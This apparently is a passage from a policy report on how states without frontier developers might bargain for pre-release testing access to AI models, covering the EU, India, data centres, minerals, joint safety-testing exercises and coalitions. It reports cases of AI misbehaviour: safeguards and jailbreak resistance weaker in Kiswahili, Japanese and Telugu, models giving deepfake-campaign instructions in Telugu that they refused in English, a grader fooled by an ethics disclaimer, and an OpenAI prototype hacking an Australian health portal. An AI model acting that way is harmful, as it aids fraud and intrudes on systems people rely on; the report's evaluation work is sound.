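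The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq). Some concerned safety, security and the use of outside evaluators. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, and campaigners were urging it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Their open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

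The Commission was also still working out what access its testers should have. On 27 November it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get access to a developer's internal models, documents and staff much as an employee would, over an extended period. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long such access should last and on what grounds a developer could delay publication of the findings. Embedded evaluation is not currently a legal requirement, but it could let testers see models that no customer had yet used.

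The EU gained a right to test models through legislation, but apparently had not used it by late November. The right still puts the Commission in a stronger position than AISI, because a developer that refuses an evaluation risks its European revenue. The US government would also find it awkward to object to European tests of a model it had already let the developer sell in Europe. It could more easily object to tests of a version without safeguards, which the developer does not sell anywhere.

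### India's market

Few excluded states could threaten as large a loss as the EU could. India's bargaining power is hard to judge because it has many users who pay little. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, calls it the largest market for AI users and developers after the United States and China, and argues that no global AI company can ignore it. He cites a report that 41 per cent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States. But Indian users provide only a fraction of the revenue from ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Bloomberg Opinion column.

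An example with assumed figures shows what a developer might lose by leaving India. The developer earns $50 billion a year, 2 per cent of it from India, and keeps 40 per cent of its Indian revenue as profit after paying for computing power. If it left, it could use the freed computing power to serve customers elsewhere and recover half the lost profit. That is plausible while computing power is scarce, and Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that demand in the United States exceeds the country's capacity.

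| | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Revenue from India | $1 billion |
| Profit from India | $400 million |
| Profit recovered from customers elsewhere | $200 million |
| Net loss from leaving India | $200 million |
| Staff, computing power and security for Indian testers | $15 million |
| Launching a month late in India | Up to $33 million |
| Total cost of evaluation access | Up to $48 million |

On these figures the developer should let the testers in. But if admitting India meant also admitting 20 other governments, at $15 million each, the cost would rise to as much as $348 million, and the developer would do better to leave. Leavitt, the American health secretary, had a similar fear in 2007 about linking virus sharing to vaccines.

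Future revenue could reverse the result again. If the developer expected its Indian business to grow fivefold, leaving would cost it $1 billion a year, more than admitting all 21 governments would. But growth is uncertain. Chatham House warns that a large population does not guarantee rapid adoption of AI, citing Indonesia, where gaps in skills and literacy limit how much its more than 280 million people use the technology.

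India would have to decide whether the threat was worth making. Suppose blocking the developer would cost Indian users $100 million a month, even after they switched to the next best product, and India would give up after one month. If the block had a 60 per cent chance of success, evaluation access would have to be worth more than about $167 million to justify it. If the need for Washington's consent reduced that chance to 12 per cent, as in the earlier example with two gatekeepers, the figure would rise to about $833 million. A government whose testing institute was not yet running could hardly value access that highly.

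India might do better by imposing the condition on every developer at once. A company that accepted could take Indian customers from those that refused, so each would have a reason to accept. The US government could prevent this by telling all American developers to refuse, but many of their customers might then switch to Chinese models. Rhodium Group describes the United States as racing to establish its AI in other countries before China can offer a full alternative. The US government would also have something to lose, even though none of the developer's $200 million would come out of its budget.

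Counting only Indian customers also understates the country's commercial importance. Indian IT companies install and maintain software for businesses around the world, and Rhodium Group expects them to help American AI reach places where American companies have little presence. A developer that left India might therefore lose some foreign customers too. But India would be reckless to restrict work that its own IT companies depend on.

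### What a refusal would cost the state

Closing a market hurts the people who use the product. Shah and Raman (2026), in *Govt's AI strategy problem*, doubt that losing the newest models would harm Indian firms much, because these models are expensive and most work does not need them. Raman's company analyses millions of Indian court orders with older and open models because using the latest ones on that scale would cost too much. They add that the United States blocked the sale of a Cray supercomputer in the late 1980s and treated strong encryption as a weapon in the 1990s, and that neither restriction stopped India's economic growth.

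Shah and Raman argued against public spending on an Indian model. They want to make it easier for Indians to buy foreign technology, so they would probably dislike a condition on market access. But if they are right about the newest models, India would lose little by refusing those models, which would make its threat to refuse more credible. Evaluation access would still be useful, because a bank that never uses a frontier model can be harmed by someone who does.

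In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects a lag to do much more harm. High-frequency trading companies invest heavily to save microseconds, and Leicht thinks AI will make competition in other industries similarly close. Governments will also need models about as good as their attackers'. Shah and Raman are more convincing on routine work such as sorting court orders, where price matters more than a small improvement in quality. Leicht is more convincing on cybersecurity, and Indian officials seem to agree, given how long they spent trying to get Mythos.

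Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, make refusing easier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models as close to the frontier and very cheap. An excluded government could also test them as thoroughly as it liked without anyone's permission, but only after their release, when nobody can recall them. Leicht warns that open models are usually a generation behind and that Chinese companies might stop publishing them once other countries depended on them. A state could keep the copies it had, but these would fall further behind.

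Users can get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Indonesians and Malaysians reached Grok this way in January, and Grok's own account on X called Malaysia's block "pretty lightweight" (eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*). Evasion reduces the loss to residents and, if they keep paying, to the developer. Businesses would find evasion harder than individuals would. A bank cannot easily run its customer service on a banned product, and a regulator can inspect its contracts and payments.

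American retaliation could do more harm than losing the product. Brookings expects Washington might object even to a cautious attempt by other countries to build independent capacity. It could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, restrict semiconductor trade, or use security relationships to discourage participation. A market condition aimed at American models would probably provoke a stronger reaction. Indonesia's and Malaysia's trade agreements, if ratified, would also restrict such conditions.

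### Bargaining as a customer

Leicht recommends that governments negotiate the terms on which they import AI. Ordinary subscriptions give a country little security because a developer can change its prices or products at any time. A government could instead sign a long-term agreement with a developer that covers the government's own use and sets conditions for sales to private companies.

Such agreements would address three risks. A supplier might raise its prices, so the country should be able to switch to another. It might divert scarce computing power to other customers, so the country should buy from providers in several places and perhaps run some models in its own data centres. Or it might cut the country off, as Anthropic did to foreign users under the American directive of June 2026. Leicht concedes that no contract can rule this out, and suggests keeping in reserve a less capable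 model developed by a close ally.

These terms concern use access, but a government could ask for evaluation access in the same negotiations. It might promise to buy a developer's models for its hospitals and tax offices for five years if its testers could examine each new version before release. The developer would gain a reliable customer and could limit testing to governments that are large buyers, which would reduce the risk of having to admit 20 other governments. The American trade agreements would allow such terms because they exempt government purchases.

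A small or poor government would have less to offer. Even a large one would need Washington's consent, but it would be seeking approval for a profitable export rather than threatening to stop one. That makes refusal harder to justify, though the Commerce Department might still refuse on security grounds.

### Data centres and energy

Data centres might give a state more influence over the US government. American companies need somewhere to put their computers, and Washington controls the export of the best chips. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates (UAE) offered capital and energy, joined the American data-centre project Stargate as its first international partner, and obtained access to advanced models. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht credits the UAE with persuading the United States to change its rules on chip exports, and calls this the only serious feat of AI bargaining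 by a middle power up to that time. But neither says that the UAE obtained a role in testing models.

India has attracted commitments of more than $300 billion for AI data centres in about a year, according to Rhodium Group, and expects to at least triple its capacity within three years. Mumbai is the world's second-cheapest major data-centre hub to build in, after Shanghai. Indian companies use little of the existing computing power, so most of the new capacity will serve customers abroad. American companies therefore have a strong reason to want Indian sites.

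India has already given away part of its leverage. Foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres can qualify for a tax holiday until 2047, and Indian states compete to offer them cheap land, water and electricity. Pant and Rahul, writing in The Indian Express, complain that "a landlord who charges no rent is simply subsidising the tenant." No public account of these concessions mentions evaluation access as a condition.

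But a tax holiday does not commit a government to approve every future project. Rhodium Group reports that a typical Indian data centre needs 30 to 40 separate approvals, and companies have yet to build much of what they have promised. India could still ask for something in return for faster approvals or guaranteed electricity. Its bargaining position may improve after construction, since a company cannot move a finished data centre to another country. Rhodium Group considers the national tax holiday fairly secure but expects pressure on state governments to revise their own concessions as residents see how few jobs the data centres create. Those governments would probably ask for jobs or money before a role in testing AI.

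Electricity may become the most valuable thing such countries can offer. Chatham House thinks it plausible that energy will be the main constraint on AI by 2030. India expects AI data centres to add about 26.3 gigawatts of demand by the 2032 financial year. It has abundant solar power, but in the second quarter of 2026 it wasted 11 per cent of its solar generation because the grid could not carry it. Data centres also need electricity at night. Companies could instead choose the Gulf states, which have cheap fossil fuels, or Canada, Sweden and Finland, where cool climates reduce the energy needed for cooling.

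A further difficulty is that many data centres belong to cloud companies, which may rent computing power to a frontier developer without controlling access to its models. Such a company could at most lobby its customers to grant evaluation access in return for a site. Google could grant that access itself, because it both runs data centres and develops frontier models.

India could offer the United States something it might value directly, a promise not to rent spare computing capacity to Chinese developers. Those developers are short of computing power, and Rhodium Group expects them to want India's spare capacity while gaps in American export controls allow them to rent it. In return, India could seek more reliable treatment from the United States. It would lose some rent and might anger China, which supplies many of the materials Indian factories need. Rhodium Group expects India to ask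 for reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a role in allied manufacturing. Evaluation access would have to compete with these requests, each of which would bring India more obvious economic benefits.

### Minerals and Pax Silica

A country that supplies a scarce mineral or component can have more leverage than one with data-centre sites, because its customers may have no other supplier. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea provide materials and memory that American companies depend on. India has a weaker position in minerals because it relies on China for critical inputs, but it can offer the United States factories and a large market.

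The United States has been bringing such suppliers into Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that India joined in February 2026. By September the group had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. These governments can no longer ask for evaluation access in return for joining, because they have already joined, but they may still negotiate over particular supplies.

Washington might also try to stop Pax Silica members from bargaining together elsewhere. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment and rejects membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The letter seems to be aimed at a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while belonging to Pax Silica,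 but its wording could also cover a group of American allies that demanded access to AI testing.

Threatening to cut off supplies would be dangerous for any of these countries. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports to win a place in AI testing, it would damage its most important technology company, and the United States could restrict the chips and cloud services that Dutch businesses use. Leicht considers such a step desperate. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea to treat the mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides, rather than use their supplies to apply pressure. That might help them resist American threats, but it would not by itself persuade Washington to let their officials test an unreleased model.

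## Whether cooperation could be traded, alone or with other states

A country with no large market or scarce minerals may still be able to offer cooperation, meaning help that a developer or foreign government cannot simply buy. Examples include reports of AI incidents, evidence from them, and support for international rules. The country could withhold this help, as Indonesia withheld its virus samples, or give it freely and hope to earn a place in testing.

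### Who would miss the help

| Help | Who would miss it | Possible substitutes | Cost to the state of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an AI incident | The developer and other possible victims | The developer's own records; another victim's report | High, because the state usually needs help too |
| Preserving evidence | Investigators | Few, if only the victim has the records | Moderate |
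| Testing models in local languages | Developers with customers who speak them | Speakers who live abroad or work for the developer | Low for the government, higher for residents |
| Joining an investigation | Foreign police | None for searches on the state's territory | High, if it wants similar help later |
| Supporting international rules | Governments that want the rules | A deal among the few states with frontier developers | Low |

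Suppose a criminal uses an American company's model to break into an Indonesian hospital. The company can see what the criminal asked the model to do, while the hospital's computers record what happened on its network. If Indonesia withheld the hospital's records, the company might not close the criminal's account, and the next victim could be another Indonesian hospital.

Indonesia could instead send the warning at once and bargain over other information, such as the hospital's detailed records. This would be easier to defend but would give up most of its leverage, as with sending virus samples only for surveillance.

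Help with investigations is harder to replace, because only Indonesian police can search a house in Surabaya. The US government, the gatekeeper that excluded states find hardest to influence, would probably miss this help more than the developer would. But police forces help each other partly because they expect help in return. A government that demanded evaluation access in exchange for a search might get no American help with its own next case.

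Withholding support for international AI rules gives a state leverage only over governments that want those rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. If both claims are right, neither government would offer Indonesia much to sign an agreement. A serious AI accident could make Indonesia's support more valuable, as fear of H5N1 once did for its virus samples.

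### The joint testing exercises

Local-language testing has the longest public record of the five. Nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

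The network has published three joint exercises. Korea AISI notes that the pilot, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had already released. The next exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards hold up in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated English test questions into nine languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute ran them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model graded the answers, and speakers of each language then checked the grades.

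Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean. Both models refused an English prompt asking how to run an advertising campaign with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson, but answered it in Telugu. One gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short passage on ethics, and the automated grader accepted that answer because it mentioned ethics.

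Such mistakes are a good reason to include people who know the language. The human reviewers disagreed with the automated grader on 15 per cent of the Telugu answers and almost 19 per cent of the Japanese ones. The members have since agreed that evaluations should account for different languages and cultures, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

The Telugu work also shows how easily others can replace a state's help. Telugu is spoken in southern India, but India does not belong to the network, so Canada's institute did the work. A single native speaker corrected machine translations and judged the answers. The Canadian contributors acknowledged that this was a weak basis for a safety test, but the network did not need India to run it.

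In July 2025 the network tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that each of the two agents behaved safely in at most about 57 per cent of tasks in every language. Some failures were technical, and the percentages are rough because there were only 156 tasks per language. Automated judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

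None of this was pre-deployment evaluation. Mistral Large, Gemma 2 and one of the July agents had open weights, so anyone could already download them. The other July agent, which Seah and colleagues call Model A, was closed, so it is less clear whether it had already been released. South Korea's institute could run it repeatedly at different settings, though, which suggests an ordinary commercial product. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the February results as a verdict on whether any model was fit for release.

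### What contributors earned

Kenya earned a larger role by contributing. In February 2025 its staff judged Kiswahili answers to questions others had written, and five months later they were writing tasks themselves. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's part in the three exercises and found no record of Kenya running a model in any of them. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks and supplied the scoring method.

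Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from authority over its content. Kenya gained some authority over content. Poverty alone does not explain its position, since Canada has no record of running models either. Both countries may have chosen to specialise, but the published documents do not establish whether they did.

Singapore gained much more. Its institute led the language tests, wrote the guide for human reviewers, ran the models on its own software and led the analysis. A small state can therefore gain influence over testing methods by doing the work, without withholding cooperation. But the models tested appear to have been public already. Singapore did not need a developer's permission to run an open-weight model, so its role is weak evidence that it could get access to an unreleased one.

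Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects. Five measured models' capabilities, and none of those documented access to a model before its release. The groups with the most independence controlled their own computing or funding. One of them, Sunbird AI in Uganda, used a foundation grant to test speech recognition in African languages. The tests needed only about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. An excluded state can afford tests like these without bargaining for access, but they come too late to influence a model's release.

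Britain's AISI remains the best example of a foreign institute that earned access to powerful models before the public had them. Chatham House notes that AISI received Claude Mythos and in April 2026 published an evaluation of its performance in simulated cyberattacks. AISI's ability to find flaws that developers want to fix probably helped it gain access. Even so, a White House request was enough to interrupt its testing five months later.

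Contributing can also use up a state's leverage. The institutes published the questions from the February exercise, so a developer can now test its safeguards in Kiswahili without asking Kenya. Kenya could keep its next questions secret, like the Indian officials in the earlier example, or ask for direct access to the model as a condition of taking part. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access and lead at least one part of the testing.

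### Who has the evidence first

In June 2026, an OpenAI prototype hacked an Australian portal that held statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI three months later. Indonesia was in the opposite position in 2006, because it had the patients and the viruses, and foreign scientists depended on what it chose to send.

Australia had heard about the event from OpenAI, so it could not bargain with a report of it. It could have offered the portal's records, which might have shown what the prototype had reached. But Australia needed OpenAI's account of the attack at least as much as OpenAI needed those records. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. The imbalance is greatest when a model escapes during the developer's training or testing,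 because the company may be the only one that knows the model exists.

A state is more likely to have the evidence first when criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer doesn't monitor that use, so the first records may be in a victim's network or on a laptop seized by local police. The state might also learn first of harm that people report offline. If fraudsters used a model to deceive Kenyans in Kiswahili, victims would go to the Kenyan police, while the developer's automated monitoring might miss the fraud. Such a miss is plausible because automated judges perform poorly in Kiswahili, though those judges were grading tests rather than monitoring real users.

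Even then, the state may have little to trade. Other possible victims would want the evidence from an open-weight attack more than a developer with an unreleased closed model would. An attack that spreads also leaves evidence in many countries. In 2017 a computer worm disrupted hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide, according to Chatham House, so no government could have kept the only sample. Evidence of a single attack also loses much of its value once the developer has fixed the flaw.

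A state would be in the best position to bargain if it had repeated local incidents that it detected quickly and that others could not observe. This would require good monitoring, and even Australia, a rich country with capable security agencies, apparently did not notice the intrusion for three months.

### Why groups can bargain and why they break up

States acting together can make their refusal to cooperate costly for a developer, even if each state's refusal alone would matter little. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would lose $5 million a year by leaving one small country but would have to spend $15 million a year supporting that country's testers if it stayed, so it would leave. If ten such countries acted together and sent a single team of testers, the developer would lose $50 million a year by leaving, more than the $15 million it would spend on supporting the team.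 A joint team would also ease the developer's fear that admitting one government means admitting twenty.

Markets add up in this way, but help with Kiswahili or evidence of a widespread attack does not. If Kenya refused to test models in Kiswahili, a developer could ask Tanzania. Let n be the number of states that could supply the same help, and q the chance that each keeps its promise to refuse. Assume that they decide independently and that one supplier is enough. The gatekeeper's chance of finding a substitute is then

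s = 1 − qⁿ

If each of five suppliers independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that at least one gives in, s, is about 0.41. With ten suppliers, it is about 0.65. The group has to include every supplier, but each additional one makes it more likely that at least one will give in.

A separate deal can tempt a member even when it would prefer the group to succeed. Suppose evaluation access is worth 40 to each of five states, and they have a 60 per cent chance of winning it if they all hold out. Each loses 4 by withholding, so its expected gain is 0.6 × 40 − 4 = 20. The developer then offers one state access to use the model, which is worth 15 to it. If that state is sure the other four will hold out, it should decline. But if it thinks each of them has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a similar offer, and one defection would ruin the attempt, the chance that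 all four hold out is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Its expected gain from holding out falls to about 12, so it should take the deal.

The temptation to settle separately is stronger if the group is seeking a rule for everyone. A state that did so could keep its access to use the models and still benefit if the others won, as countries that never stopped sharing viruses benefited from the PIP Framework. The group could reserve evaluation access for members that held out, but it would then struggle to claim that it spoke for all excluded states.

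Chatham House uses "alignment" to describe a deal in which a country, acting alone, offers public data, energy or preferential treatment to an American or Chinese company in return for advanced AI. It prefers coordination among middle powers, partly because alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It thinks a bloc could appeal to interests its members share with the companies, which need customers' trust and do not want an attack that disrupts whole systems. The advice is sensible, but a country that fears an imminent attack may not be able to wait for a bloc to form.

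### The groups that exist

Indonesia was unusually well placed to gather support. Most of the governments behind the Jakarta Declaration, and most of the Non-Aligned Movement's 112 members, risked little by backing Indonesia because they did not have to withhold anything themselves. Their support mattered because the World Health Assembly makes decisions by consensus.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) cites a United Nations report that found a similar number of countries, 118, mostly in the Global South, taking part in none of the major international AI initiatives. They can meet in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but developers do not need its approval to release a model. Wilkinson and colleagues add that many governments in the Global South care more about obtaining AI infrastructure, data and computing power than about regulation. A bloc that wanted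 those things could probably be satisfied without a place in testing.

None of the groups discussed here appears to have made its support for AI rules conditional on such a place. Stauffacher comes closest to proposing such a condition, but he writes for ICT4Peace, a Geneva foundation, not for a bloc. He argues that most countries will accept binding rules on extreme AI risks only if the same agreement gives them access to AI. He warns that many in the Global South think the nuclear powers never properly delivered the peaceful technology promised in the non-proliferation treaty, and he wants access to AI to come early and with funding.

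However, he uses "access" mainly to mean help with adapting open models, shared regional computing and public funding for open models. His plan leaves shared testing methods to voluntary cooperation. Even if every developing country adopted his condition, they could get all the access he describes and still have no role in testing an unreleased American model.

Middle powers already cooperate on technology without the United States or China. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* counts 186 such arrangements between 2020 and July 2025, involving countries such as India, Germany and South Korea. These can give a country alternatives and so make it easier to refuse. But the same countries also deal with the two superpowers whenever it suits them. India eased restrictions on Chinese technology a few weeks after joining the US-led Pax Silica. That flexibility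 is useful to India but would make it an unreliable member of a group that had promised to refuse something together.

Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends small groups of states that supply different parts of the AI supply chain. This partly avoids the problem of substitutes, because a French maker of chip materials cannot easily replace a Swedish maker of lasers. But a group that restricts exports can lose its leverage if the buyer develops its own suppliers, as Liu notes South Korea did after Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to it in 2019.

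The testing network is poorly suited to bargaining. Chatham House points out that the network's founders did not design it for political action, and the United States is a member. The other nine members could agree to run joint tests only when every participant had direct access to the model. They would give up little by doing so, but this would put pressure on the institutes leading the tests rather than on a developer with an unreleased model, which could keep using American testers.

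### Brokering instead of refusing

A state on good terms with both superpowers might gain more by helping them deal with each other than by refusing to help either. Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and the UK as places where governments could set up private channels for an AI-driven cyber crisis. A small state that refuses to cooperate may be ignored, but a mediator becomes more useful as the superpowers' distrust grows. Mediating also doesn't require a state to endanger anyone or defend a threat.

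Singapore would need a technical role, beyond hosting talks, to learn what an unreleased model can do. American and Chinese officials may not believe the tests that the other country runs on its own models. An institute that both governments trusted could run the same test on a model from each country and report whether the models stayed below an agreed limit. The institute would then have evaluation access because both governments needed a neutral tester.

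Neither the United States nor China has asked for a neutral state to test its models. Washington would worry that a tester with access to both countries' models might leak American secrets to China, and Beijing would worry about leaks to the United States. Remote testing would keep the tester from obtaining the weights, but the tester would still learn what the models can do. The two governments can also talk directly, and in May 2026 they said they would resume the dialogue on AI safety that they had paused in 2024. If several states offered to act as neutral testers, the superpowers could choose whichever asked for the least in return.

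Brokering therefore suits a few states with technical skill and the trust of both sides. Singapore may be one, given its work on the joint tests. Indonesia or Kenya would find that role harder, but either could still offer tests that reflect local languages and kinds of fraud. A state that withheld this help on its own would gain little as long as the developer could find another speaker of the language.
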